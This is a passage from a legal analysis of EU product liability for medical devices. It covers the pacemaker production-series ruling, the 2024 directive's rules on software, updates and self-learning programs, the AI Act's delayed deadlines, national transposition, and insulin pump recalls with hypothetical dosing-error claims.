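Boston Scientific argued that only the expectations of specialist doctors should count, and that specialists know no implant is perfectly reliable. The Federal Court disagreed when it referred the defibrillator case to the EU court in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen an den Gerichtshof der Europäischen Union* (2013). It reasoned that a heart patient faces some risks even with a working defibrillator, but that the case concerned the device itself failing, and the patient, not the doctor, bears that risk. It saw much to support the view that patients are entitled to expect a failure rate close to zero.

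The EU court did not adopt that figure. It began with the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, which it said depends on the product's purpose, its objective properties, and the particular needs of its intended users. Pacemakers and defibrillators keep especially vulnerable people alive, so those people are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. The court said the devices' lack of safety lay in their "abnormal potential for damage". It concluded that when a court finds a potential defect in a group or production series, it may classify every device in it as defective.

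The last step is rather quick, because a high standard of safety does not by itself explain why a pacemaker with a perfectly good seal falls below it. Advocate General Yves Bot supplied some of the missing reasoning in the independent opinion he gave the court before it ruled. In a passage that Leigh Day's *Consumer Safety Law Update* quotes, he wrote that belonging to a defective group suggests that the product "has potential for failure itself". On this reasoning, the defect is the risk of failure, which an engineer's report put at 17 to 20 times the usual level for these pacemakers. B. was entitled to a pacemaker with roughly the usual risk and did not get one, whether or not her own seal would have held.

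In the pacemaker case, the risk shared by all the devices made every one of them defective, whereas the blood authorities had cited a risk common to every bag of blood to defend the infected ones.

The EU court did not say how much additional risk is too much. The German judgments provide little help, because the engineer had written his report for another lawsuit and Boston Scientific did not challenge the figure in time. In May 2015 the company argued that its pacemakers were safer than comparable ones, but by then the Federal Court could not consider it. Four cases were confirmed among 46,000 defibrillators, or about one in 11,500. Hickinbottom later accepted a hip stem with a higher reported fracture rate, but a patient may die if a defibrillator gives no shock.

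The law firm Noerr also suggested, in *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015), that a court may find a defect more readily when the possible injury is more severe. It thought the judgments left open whether a single failure could be enough to treat a whole series as defective.

A patient whose implant has failed can still lose a liability claim. Voigt (2024), in *(Medizin-)Produkthaftung zwischen traditionellem und extensivem Produktfehlerbegriff*, discusses a 2023 decision in which the Federal Court did not hold a manufacturer liable for the risk that its artificial hip would fracture. The ceramic insert had broken, but the Bundesgerichtshof (2023) recorded the lower court's finding that the patient had not proved a defect that caused the break.

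In the pacemaker case, the Federal Court applied the EU ruling and AOK won. It did not matter whether the decaying seals were a manufacturing or design defect. The development risk defence also failed. The engineer had called the fault unforeseeable, but added that the seals in the affected batches fell short of the safety standards of 1999 and that better ones could have been made that year.

### Surgery as damage

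The insurers needed more than a finding of defect, because the 1985 directive covers only certain kinds of damage. One is damage "caused by death or by personal injuries". The three patients had suffered an operation, but none had suffered a heart attack or a collapse because of the device.

The EU court read the phrase broadly. It said that compensation must cover whatever is needed to remove the harmful consequences and restore the level of safety that the patient was entitled to expect. If only surgery can do that, the maker must pay for the surgery. The court thought this was clearly the case for the pacemakers, since Guidant itself had advised doctors to consider replacing them.

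The defibrillators were harder, because Guidant had advised only a change of setting. In its 2013 reference, the Federal Court had doubted that F. needed an operation. It reasoned that with the magnet function off, the defibrillator would still treat dangerous rhythms and store data. Doctors would need a programming device to suspend treatment temporarily, but this made the defibrillator less convenient without making it less safe, and product liability does not compensate for inconvenience. The EU court left the German courts to decide whether the operation was necessary, reminding them how vulnerable these patients were. In June 2015 the Federal Court held that the defibrillator was defective but sent the case back to Düsseldorf, because nobody had established whether changing the setting would have been enough.

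The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised this part of the ruling in *Don't skip a beat*. If a court decides that an operation was unnecessary, the patient may bring a claim against the surgeon. Surgeons would then have a reason to follow the manufacturer's advice even when they thought it too cautious about operating, and nobody would check that advice. He wanted courts to give more weight to the treating doctor's judgment. That seems right, at least where the doctor had good reason to distrust a change of setting. It would also protect patients from manufacturers that recommend a remedy because it costs them less.

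### Paying for devices that worked

The obvious objection to the ruling is that it compensates people who were not affected by any fault. Guidant later estimated that 90 to 250 of the 28,000 remaining pacemakers would fail. If surgeons had replaced them all, they would have performed more than a hundred operations for each failure prevented, and Guidant would have had to pay for every operation.

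Sanchez-Graells added that manufacturers may raise their prices to cover the cost, so that poorer patients can no longer afford the devices. He also criticised the court for not considering whether the claimants, as insurers whose business is to bear medical risks, should bear some of this risk themselves.

The court answered that the directive aims to divide risk fairly between maker and patient. That is a brief answer, but the facts support it. No test could show whose pacemaker would fail. A patient who depended on hers could wait to find out, and perhaps die, or she could have the operation. If the maker were liable only for pacemakers that had actually failed, the cautious patient would bear the cost of a danger that the maker had created. She would also have to prove a fault that nobody could detect in advance. Bot gave a further reason, which Ewa Butkiewicz describes in In Principle's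 *New criterion for evaluating product safety*: liability for a high probability of harm can help to prevent the harm. (Bot also relied on the EU's commitments to protecting health. Boston Scientific asked the court to reopen the hearing so that it could respond to those arguments, but the court refused and did not rely on them in its ruling.)

The insurers' role makes little difference, because they were enforcing the patients' own claims. A rule that freed the manufacturer from liability whenever an insurer had paid would just move the cost to everyone who pays premiums. The point about prices is more serious, though neither side has offered figures.

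### Production series in the 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council incorporated the ruling into recital 30 of the 2024 directive, explaining that some products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, carry an especially high risk and so give rise to particularly high safety expectations. A court should therefore be able to find a product defective without establishing its "actual defectiveness" if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective".

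The court spoke of a potential defect in a group or series, whereas the recital mentions only a series and requires a product already proven defective. Read strictly, the recital would make some claims harder. But it refers to one proven product, which suggests that one may be enough, a point Noerr considered unsettled. The legislators also said they wanted to reflect the court's recent case law, so judges will probably read the recital as preserving the 2015 rule.

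Noerr doubted that the German judgments applied beyond implants. The recital is not limited to implants, so an insulin pump worn outside the body could well qualify. A program that screens healthy people for eye disease is less like a life-sustaining device. In any case, the recital allows but does not require courts to make the finding.

### Every copy of a build

In one respect the rule suits software better than pacemakers. Guidant's seals decayed individually, and most would probably have lasted. Every copy of a build, meaning one fixed version of a program, contains the same instructions. If one build of an insulin program loses its record of a dose when the sensor disconnects at the wrong moment, and gives the dose again, an expert who finds that error in one patient's pump has shown that every pump running the build has it.

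The pacemaker ruling matters mainly for a patient whose sensor has never lost its connection, and whose pump has therefore always given the right dose. The maker will say her pump is safe, but she can reply that, like B., she has been living with an abnormal risk.

But she has no claim unless she has suffered damage. If the maker can correct the program overnight, her position is closer to that of a defibrillator patient who needed only a new setting. She might recover the cost of an operation if the program ran inside an implant that surgeons had to remove to fix the program. Otherwise the series rule mainly helps patients whom the error has already injured. They can rely on another patient's proof that the build is defective, and under the 2024 directive's recitals, courts should presume the causal link if the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

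If one version of a retinal diagnostic program proves to miss too much disease, everyone it has cleared may need another examination. The EU court's principle of restoring the expected level of safety might cover the cost of these examinations. However, the court's ruling concerned surgery, which injures the body in a way that photographing an eye does not.

The comparison with a production series also becomes weaker when the same build is used with different equipment. One pump may have a mechanical limit that stops a double dose, while another running the same program does not. A retinal program may read pictures from one make of camera well but miss disease in the darker pictures from another. Patients also differ between hospitals, and a program that works for one group may do badly for another. Because the danger comes from both the build and its surroundings, it would make sense for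 a court to define the series by whatever the proof of defect depended on. If the error appears only with one make of camera, the series should be the installations that use that camera.

Settings are less of an obstacle, because the finding of defect did not depend on how F.'s own defibrillator was set, even though the device was dangerous only with its magnet function on. Turning the function off mattered to whether he needed surgery. By analogy, a maker could not easily defend a dosing program by saying that careful users disable the dangerous option, especially if the pump ships with that option on.

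A claimant must prove the defect separately for each version of a program, because an error in version 4.1 may survive in 4.2, or a programmer may have removed it without noticing. The maker can compare the two versions, but a patient usually cannot. She also cannot rely on the update alone, because under recital 35 the release of a new version does not in itself show that the old one was defective. Programs that keep learning from their own users add a further difficulty, because after a few months each copy may behave differently. A claimant would then have to find the defect in something the copies still share, such as the way they learn or the lack of any limit on what they can learn to do.

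## How the EU's 2024 directive treats software

The pacemaker ruling helps patients only if a product injured them. A pacemaker is a product, but under the 1985 directive it was unclear whether a dosing app or a diagnostic website was one. The 2024 directive settles this by including software in its definition of a product. It also gives courts a longer list of circumstances to consider when deciding whether a product is defective, and keeps manufacturers liable for software they can still change after sale. No court has applied the directive yet, so its effect on medical software can only be inferred from the text and older cases.

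### Programs with no physical object

The 1985 directive defined a product as a movable thing, which was enough to cover a program inside a machine. If an insulin pump's dosing program was wrong, the pump was unsafe, and the pump was clearly a product. It was less clear whether the definition covered programs that people obtained separately. A patient who downloads a dosing app to her phone receives no physical object from its maker, and a clinic that sends retinal photographs to a program on a remote server doesn't receive even a copy of the program.

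The 1985 directive also counts electricity as a product. A claimant could cite this to argue that a product need not be a solid object, and the maker could reply that the drafters named electricity because intangible things would not otherwise count. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes the status of software under that directive as disputed, and the European Parliament and Council gave legal uncertainty about the word "product" as one reason for a new directive.

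Article 4 of the 2024 directive lists software as a product, and under recital 13 this applies however the user gets it. A pump's built-in program, a downloaded app and a program on a server are all products. So is a digital file that controls a machine, such as a file for 3D printing a bone plate. Information is not a product, which matters most for chatbots.

It is less clear whether the legislators changed the law or only confirmed it. They wrote in recital 13 that they were clarifying the point. But the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) describes an extension from physical products to standalone software, and the German government told the Bundestag that product liability would cover software "in future". Someone injured by an app that reached the market in 2025 would benefit from showing that software was already a product under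 the 1985 law. The recital supports that argument somewhat, but a statement from 2024 is weak evidence of what an earlier legislature meant.

### Developers, hospitals and volunteers

Under recital 13, software developers, including providers of AI systems, are manufacturers. If one company trains a model to read retinal photographs and another builds it into a camera, a patient can sue both when a defect in the model makes the camera defective. The camera company may agree not to recover its losses from a small software supplier, but that agreement doesn't affect the patient's claim.

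A hospital that writes its own software may be a manufacturer under the directive, but one that only uses a program it has bought is not. Article 4 includes a person who develops a product for their own use, and the directive also covers products put into service without being sold. Recital 26 gives medical devices as an example and treats products made for a publicly funded service as still having an economic character. A public hospital that writes a program to decide which emergency patients to treat first could therefore face strict liability for it.

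The directive does not cover volunteers who write free, open-source software if they develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. If a group of programmers with diabetes publishes a dosing program that anyone may copy and change, a user who receives a wrong dose has no claim against them under the directive. If a company builds the same program into its pump, the company is liable for the program's defects, but the volunteers are still not liable. Supplying software without charge can still be a commercial activity. For example, a company that gives away an app in return for personal data is acting commercially, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other software.

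### Services that a device needs

Many medical devices depend on a service that runs elsewhere. The directive treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. For example, a child's glucose sensor may send its readings to a company's server, which sounds an alarm on her mother's phone when the child's blood sugar drops. The sensor cannot alert the mother without the server, so the alarm service is a component, and a fault in it can make the sensor defective. The directive does not cover services as such, so a radiologist who reads scans from home is outside it.

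The sensor's maker is responsible for the service only if the service is within its control, meaning that the maker supplies it or has authorised or consented to its supply by someone else. Under recital 18, a maker does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or not forbidding a service. A pump company is therefore not responsible for an app merely because it lets the app read its data, but it is responsible for another company's app that it presents as part of its pump system.

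Internet access does not count as a component, since manufacturers cannot control it. But they can control how a product responds when the connection fails, so a sensor that goes offline without any sign that the alarms have stopped could be defective.

### Two routes to a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, which is the old test, or the safety that EU or national law requires. The second test could make some cases much simpler. If the law requires a pump to sound an alarm when its tube is blocked, and the software doesn't trigger it, the patient does not have to argue about what the public expects.

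A pump that meets every legal requirement can still be defective under the first route. Hickinbottom and Andrews had likewise treated regulatory approval as evidence for the maker but not as a defence. Not every breach of a regulation will prove a defect either, since a company that registers its pump a week late has broken the law without making the pump less safe.

Under Article 10, breaking a mandatory safety requirement only creates a presumption of defect, which the maker can rebut. But if a lack of legally required safety is itself a defect, it is hard to see what remains to rebut. Perhaps the maker could show that it provided the same protection in another way, such as a vibrating alert instead of a sound.

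### Nine circumstances

The 1985 directive named three circumstances that a court had to consider. Article 7 of the 2024 directive names nine, and the list is still not exhaustive, because a court must consider all the circumstances.

The directive now lists a product's presentation together with its characteristics, including its design, technical features and instructions. Suppose a company advertises an insulin pump that lets people sleep through the night, but an instruction to check their glucose every three hours appears on page 60 of the manual. The advertisement raises the level of safety users are entitled to expect, and the manual may not lower it. Under recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

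That recital is slightly at odds with the *Wilkes* example of a spinal patient who knowingly accepted a risk of paralysis. A warning should probably still count if the patient can act on it, such as an instruction to remove the pump before an MRI scan, but a warning that the program may sometimes choose the wrong dose should count for little because she can't act on it.

Reasonably foreseeable use includes ordinary mistakes, and the legislators gave lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children as examples. A father entering his daughter's breakfast into an insulin-dosing program may type 80 grams of carbohydrate instead of 8. If the program accepts the figure and gives ten times the insulin she needs for the meal, its maker will have difficulty arguing that his mistake was unreasonable misuse.

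A court must also consider any ability of the product to learn or acquire new features after sale. For example, an implanted defibrillator might gradually adjust its criteria for a dangerous rhythm to suit its wearer's heart. Even if it is safe on the day of surgery, the court has to consider how far its settings could change afterwards.

Another circumstance is the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with this one. Many pumps take readings from another company's sensor. If an update makes the sensor send readings every minute instead of every five, a pump still programmed for five-minute gaps will underestimate a steep fall in glucose and keep delivering insulin. The pump may be defective even though nothing inside it has changed, provided its maker could reasonably have foreseen the problem.

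The time of supply remains on the list, but if the maker keeps control of the product after supply, the relevant time is when that control ends. A court would judge an ordinary steel hip implant by the expectations of the year the maker sold it, but a pump that receives updates by those of a later year.

Courts consider safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, when deciding whether a product is defective. Failure to meet these requirements is also a separate basis for finding a defect. A hospital pump that accepts wireless commands without verifying the sender could be defective. If an attacker uses this weakness to change a patient's dose, the attack does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient.

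Recalls and other safety interventions by an authority or the company also count, but under recital 34 they do not in themselves create a presumption of defect. If a company tells hospitals to stop using its diagnostic program with one type of camera, a patient whose disease the program missed with that camera can rely on the notice, but she will need other evidence too. The UK Supreme Court took much the same approach to the withdrawal of metal hips. The rule also makes it less costly for a company to issue a warning early, before it knows how serious the problem is.

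The needs of the intended users can raise the standard, as they did for pacemaker patients. Diabetes can damage eyesight, so an insulin pump that warns of dangerously low glucose only in small grey letters may be unsafe for its users, even if its designers can read the screen easily.

The last circumstance concerns products that exist to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms. It would cover a low-glucose alarm that fails to sound. Under the old law, its maker might have argued that the alarm was useless but not dangerous. A court need not find a defect every time such a product fails, though, and an alarm that misses one low reading in a million might still be safe enough.

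The nine circumstances do not include whether the maker could have avoided the danger or how useful the product is. Burton thought the drafters of the 1985 list would have included avoidability if they had wanted courts to consider it. His argument is slightly stronger now that the list has nine items and still omits avoidability. But the directive also keeps the reference to all circumstances, which counted against his argument, so EU courts could still follow either view.

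### Better products and later updates

Article 7 ends by protecting makers from having a product found defective for the "sole reason" that a better product, including an update, exists.

An update may still give an injured patient useful evidence. If the manufacturer states in the release notes for version 4.2 of a dosing program that the update stops the program from repeating a dose after a lost connection, she can use the notes to show that version 4.1 repeated doses. The repeated dose is then the defect, and the update only helped her discover it.

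Under the 1985 directive, a product was not defective merely because a better one came out later. The 2024 directive extends this rule to better products already on sale. A company can therefore sell a basic pump alongside an expensive one with more safeguards, so long as the basic pump is safe enough. Andrews's comparison with established hips remains possible because she used it to assess what people were entitled to expect, and did not treat a better hip as proof of a defect by itself.

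### When a maker gives up control

A maker keeps control of a product as long as it can supply software updates, either itself or through somebody else, even if it has never promised or sent one. It also controls any component, update or modification that it provides, authorises or consents to. A wireless pump will therefore usually stay within its maker's control as long as the update system works.

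If the system is still working when the pump injures somebody, the maker has not given up control, and Article 7 does not provide a date for that case. The date of the injury seems the natural choice, because a later date would mean judging the pump by standards that did not exist when it did the harm.

Because the directive's definition of control depends on the ability to update a product, a company probably cannot end its control of a pump just by announcing that it no longer supports it. It might have to shut down the update system. A company could also sell a pump that cannot receive updates, so that its control would end on the day of sale. This would be risky, because an internet-connected pump that nobody can repair might well be defective from the start.

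Control also affects the maker's defences. Under Article 11(2), a maker can no longer escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale if the defect is due to any of the following within its control:

- a related service, such as the remote alarm
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates or upgrades needed to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

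A missing update is not automatically a defect. Under recital 51, the directive does not impose a duty to provide updates, and the patient must still show that her pump was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Article 11(2) only prevents the maker from arguing in its defence that the pump was safe when it was new.

The article is not limited to security updates. A maker might argue that it is, because the recital is mainly about cybersecurity, but the article's wording should prevail because recitals help to interpret a directive's articles and cannot narrow them. For example, if doctors begin prescribing a more concentrated insulin and an old pump cannot adjust for it, the missing update may well be necessary to maintain safety, even though it has nothing to do with attackers.

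### A pump sold in 2027

Suppose a company sells a sound insulin pump on 1 March 2027. On 10 June 2029 the company releases a software update with an error that may make the pump repeat a dose when a wearer travels west and sets the clock back. On 4 February 2030 a woman flies from Vienna to Lisbon, changes the clock, receives a second dose and has a seizure.

The 2024 directive governs her claim because the pump reached the market after 8 December 2026. The company can prove that in March 2027 the pump had no defect. Under the 1985 directive, that proof would probably have defeated a claim based on the pump. Article 11(2) removes this defence because the company supplied the update that contained the error.

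The company could still update the pump in February 2030, so the court would ask what people were entitled to expect of a pump at that time. The date may matter more in a closer case. If all established pumps check for repeated doses by 2030, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that such checks were rare in 2027. Her right to claim ends ten years after the sale, on 1 March 2037, unless the update was large enough to restart that period.

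If the company had sent no update, its liability would depend on why one was needed. Researchers might have shown in 2028 that a stranger could send commands to the pump. If an attacker did so in 2030, the company could not rely on the pump's good condition in 2027 as a defence, because it had failed to supply a security update necessary for safety.

The company would have a better defence if it had supplied the security update and the patient had ignored repeated requests to install it. It could argue that installation was outside its control, and a court could reduce or refuse her compensation if she had been careless. The argument about control would be weaker if the pump could have installed the update automatically while charging.

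The company could also keep its defence if technicians at her hospital had replaced the program without the company's consent. The hospital might then be liable as a manufacturer.

### When a change makes a new product

The hospital would become a manufacturer if its technicians had substantially modified the pump and it had then supplied the pump or put it into service. A modification is substantial if it meets the test in the relevant product safety rules. If those rules contain no test, Article 4 sets two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

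An update that allows an adult pump to treat toddlers would probably meet both conditions if the maker had not planned for it. It gives the pump a new purpose, and an error that an adult would barely notice could kill a small child. An update that only corrects a spelling mistake would meet neither condition. The clock error in the 2029 update is harder to classify. It increased the risk and, in a sense, changed the pump's performance, but the company was not trying to make the pump do anything new. It seems more sensible to call the error a defect in a routine update than to treat the updated pump as a new product.

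The test gives manufacturers a reason to write broad risk assessments. If the first assessment included possible future use by toddlers, the company could argue that the later update was not substantial and so did not restart the ten-year period. The company would still be liable if the update made the pump defective, because Article 11(2) covers software updates of any size.

The law treats a substantially modified product as a new product from the time of the change. If someone other than the original maker modified it, that person can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part the modification did not affect. For example, a hospital that installed a new program on a pump might prove that a failed motor, not the program, caused the harm.

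Under recital 40, continuous learning by an AI system can also amount to a substantial modification. A program could therefore become a new product without anyone deciding to change it. If its behaviour had shifted slightly every night for two years, the parties might find it very difficult to agree on when it became a new product.

### Programs that learn after sale

Infections often increase the amount of insulin people need. Suppose a dosing program learns from its user's recent readings, and she has a chest infection for three weeks. The program learns to give larger doses. She recovers, but the doses stay high for several nights, and she has a seizure. No programmer chose those doses, and the company says it could not have predicted what the program would learn from her illness.

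Recital 32 was written with such cases in mind.

The European Parliament and Council reasoned that people can legitimately expect makers to design software that prevents hazardous behaviour. They concluded that makers who give a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

The recital is better read as preventing the company from excusing harmful behaviour on the ground that it did not expect its program to learn it. Read literally, the recital would make the company liable for any harmful behaviour the program had learned, even if the program was not defective. But Article 7 treats learning as one circumstance among several, and Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect. The court would therefore ask whether people were entitled to expect a program that limited how far its doses could rise, or that reduced them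 promptly after an illness. A limit would have been easy to include, so the patient has a good case even on the narrower reading.

The company would also struggle to argue that the defect arose after sale. Under recital 50, a maker remains liable for defects that machine-learning algorithms within its control produce later. Even if the pump could no longer receive updates, the patient could argue that it had been defective since the first day because it lacked the limit.

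Many medical AI programs do not learn after sale. A program that reads retinal photographs may learn from a million of them during development and then stay the same until the company releases another version. It may still make an error its developers did not expect when a patient's eye is unusual. Because the program cannot continue to learn, a court would have to judge that error mainly by the other circumstances in Article 7.

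### Medical device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 sets most of the legal safety requirements for medical products, and it covers software with a medical purpose as well as hardware. Makers must design software to perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use, and must reduce the danger if a single part fails. A pump that keeps delivering insulin at the same rate after its sensor fails might breach that requirement.

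Requirements as general as these will not always make the patient's case much easier to prove. To show that the maker should have done more about a failed sensor, she may need the same experts and comparisons with other pumps as under the entitled-expectation standard. Exact figures, such as how loud an alarm should be, usually appear in voluntary technical standards. The second route in Article 7 will therefore help most where the law itself contains a specific rule.

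The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those on risk management, data governance and human oversight. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The EU has postponed these requirements. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set another deadline in August 2028. The August deadline appears to apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which would include most medical devices.

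A patient injured by a pump's AI in early 2028 therefore probably could not use the AI Act to show that the pump lacked legally required safety. She could still argue that people were entitled to expect precautions that the EU had already judged necessary. The company would reply that the EU had deliberately given it more time. That is a good defense against a claim that it broke the AI Act, but a weaker one under the entitled-expectation standard, because a delay in regulation does not oblige patients to accept a dangerous pump.

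The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. Breaching it would not usually make a medical chatbot unsafe, but it might if a patient followed dangerous advice because she believed a doctor had written it.

### Products on either side of the start date

The 2024 directive originally applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still covered those supplied before that date. A product first supplied on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026, closed the gap by changing the wording so that the directive applies to products supplied after 8 December.

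Which rules apply depends on when the product was sold, not when the injury occurred. If a company sells one pump in November 2026 and an identical one in January 2027, and both injure their wearers in 2033, the first patient has to claim under the old rules, while the second can claim under the new ones.

Suppose the pump with the clock error had reached the market in November 2026, before the 2024 directive applied, and the faulty update had still arrived in June 2029. If the update was a substantial modification, the pump became a new product in 2029 and the 2024 directive applies. Otherwise the pump itself stays under the 1985 directive, and the company can argue that the defect arose after the sale.

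The patient could reply that the update is software and therefore a product, and that it reached the market in 2029. The definition in Article 4 supports her. But under recital 58, an ordinary update does not affect the ten-year period for the original product, which suggests that the legislators saw the update as part of that product. Her argument is still serious, because the recital concerns the pump's expiry period and does not settle whether she can sue over the update separately.

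Programs on a server raise a similar difficulty, since no separate copy reaches each user. If a company opened a retinal diagnosis website in 2025, it might have placed the program on the market only then, or it might do so again with every major version. The directive has no specific rule for this.

### National laws in December 2026

The directive does not apply directly in member states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Each state had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken earlier steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

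Germany's parliament passed a new product liability law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. At least four states, including Germany, had adopted laws by early December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but the new rules were due to start only on 1 January 2027. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft but that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

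Patients can lose money if a state is late in implementing the directive, because they generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it becomes national law. Judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as that law's wording allows. They might read "movable" as including software, but they could hardly read the rule about missing updates into an old statute that expressly excuses defects arising after sale. The patient might then have a claim against the state for missing the deadline, but that would be a separate and more difficult case.

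States that act on time may not adopt stricter or milder rules than the directive's, except where it allows them. For example, it leaves compensation for pain and suffering largely to national law, and Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers the development risk defence. Some other differences may end up in court. Denmark wants to keep a separate rule that makes distributors prove they were not at fault, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits it.

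The directive does not bind Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies. Northern Ireland must implement it despite being outside the EU, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. A patient in Belfast could therefore gain a clear right to sue the maker of a faulty dosing app, while a patient in Liverpool using the same app would still have to argue that the app was a product.

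## A dosing error in an automated insulin system

An automated insulin system may change a patient's dose 288 times a day, often while she is asleep. If one of those doses is wrong, she may never find out which. The 2024 directive gives injured people some help by letting them demand the maker's records and requiring courts to presume certain facts in their favour. How much this helps depends on the kind of error.

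### How a closed-loop system works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. If they get too little insulin, their glucose rises, and after some hours they may develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin can lower their glucose enough to cause a seizure or death the same night.

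A closed-loop system consists of a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. The sensor has a thin filament under the skin and typically sends a reading every five minutes. The algorithm uses the trend in the latest readings to predict the glucose level perhaps half an hour ahead, then raises or lowers the slow trickle of background insulin. Some algorithms also trigger a larger single dose (a bolus) when the predicted level is too high. The pump delivers the insulin, the next readings reflect its effect, and the calculation starts again.

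Many systems also have a phone app. Some apps mainly display readings and repeat the pump's alarms, but the Omnipod 5 app sends commands to the pump. Insulet makes the Omnipod 5, and another company, Dexcom, makes the sensor.

Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so users normally still have to enter their meals. A bolus calculator then suggests a dose, roughly as follows:

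*dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active*

Suppose one unit of insulin covers 15 grams of carbohydrate, or lowers a woman's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). She is about to eat 45 grams, her glucose is 190 and her target is 110. She needs 3 units for the food and 2 for the high reading. If 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still working, the calculator subtracts them and suggests 3.5. She approves that dose herself, but the algorithm gives doses overnight without anyone's approval.

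### Three recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes notices of faults in these systems. It uses the word "recall" even when users keep the device and the company corrects it, and it puts the most dangerous faults in Class I.

The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes a Class I recall over a fault in the app's bolus calculator. If a user typed a dose of less than one unit without a leading zero, the app dropped the decimal point. A user who typed .2 would see 2 units, and one who typed .20 might see 20, a hundred times the intended dose. The pump would deliver that dose if the user confirmed it without noticing the error. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, and two injuries and no deaths were reported. Insulet released a corrected version on 7 December 2023, and after 20 December the old version stopped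 working until users updated it. The FDA also listed handheld controllers supplied in the EU among the affected products.

Tandem Diabetes Care, another American company, released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app in February 2024. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the insulin pump's battery. When the battery ran out, the pump stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 devices, with 224 injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024. Some users still had the problem after installing the first correction, so Tandem released another in August.

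In November 2025 Abbott told users to dispose of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave readings below the true glucose level. People who relied on those readings might skip insulin they needed. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected and that none of the deaths had occurred in the United States. In a closed loop, the same false readings would cause the algorithm to withhold insulin without a human decision.

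These are only counts of reports, and they depend on what the company includes. For a speaker fault that shut down some of Tandem's t:slim X2 pumps, the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* listed 59 injuries. The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) gave the same figure along with 700 adverse events, a category that included any confirmed high glucose.

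Even so, the error that could multiply a dose by a hundred led to two reported injuries, while faults that stopped or reduced insulin led to hundreds. In the latest and largest case, Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported 1,248 serious injuries, but no deaths, linked to Tandem Mobi pumps that suspended insulin after falsely detecting blockages. A user might notice "20" on a confirmation screen, but she may sleep through hours without insulin.

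### A wrong dose that looks right

Tandem corrected a less visible error in February 2025. If the sensor lost its connection for a while, and glucose was above 255 mg/dL just before or after the gap, the pump could miscalculate the glucose trend and deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists only 63 pumps. Tandem phoned the affected customers and told them to turn automatic dosing off.

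In a hypothetical case, another American company sells a pump with a similar error in April 2027 to the parents of a six-year-old boy in Cologne. One night in October, his glucose is 260 mg/dL when he rolls onto the sensor and blocks its signal. The signal returns thirty minutes later with a reading of 200. His glucose has been falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, so it should reach about 140 in another thirty minutes. The faulty program instead calculates a rise of 1 mg/dL a minute and predicts 230.

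One unit of insulin lowers the boy's glucose by 100 mg/dL, and his target is 110. The right correction is 0.3 units, but the pump gives him 1.2. A dose of that size is not unusual for him, but the extra 0.9 units are enough to take his glucose 90 mg/dL below the target, to about 20. The pump stops the background insulin as new readings show the fall, but it cannot remove the insulin already delivered. Its alarm sounds under his duvet, and the phone app that should have woken his parents has crashed. He has a long seizure that leaves him with lasting memory problems. The company announces the error three weeks later.

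Germany's new product liability law would govern his claim. *How new EU product liability rules will impact the healthcare sector*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the law as a one-to-one implementation of the directive.

### What people are entitled to expect of a child's pump

The court would have to consider the needs of the pump's intended users. The Omnipod 5 is for people aged two and over, and the boy's pump is also meant for children. A sleeping six-year-old can't recognise falling glucose or check a dose, so people are probably entitled to expect extra safeguards in the program after a gap in readings, such as waiting for two or three new readings before ordering a bolus.

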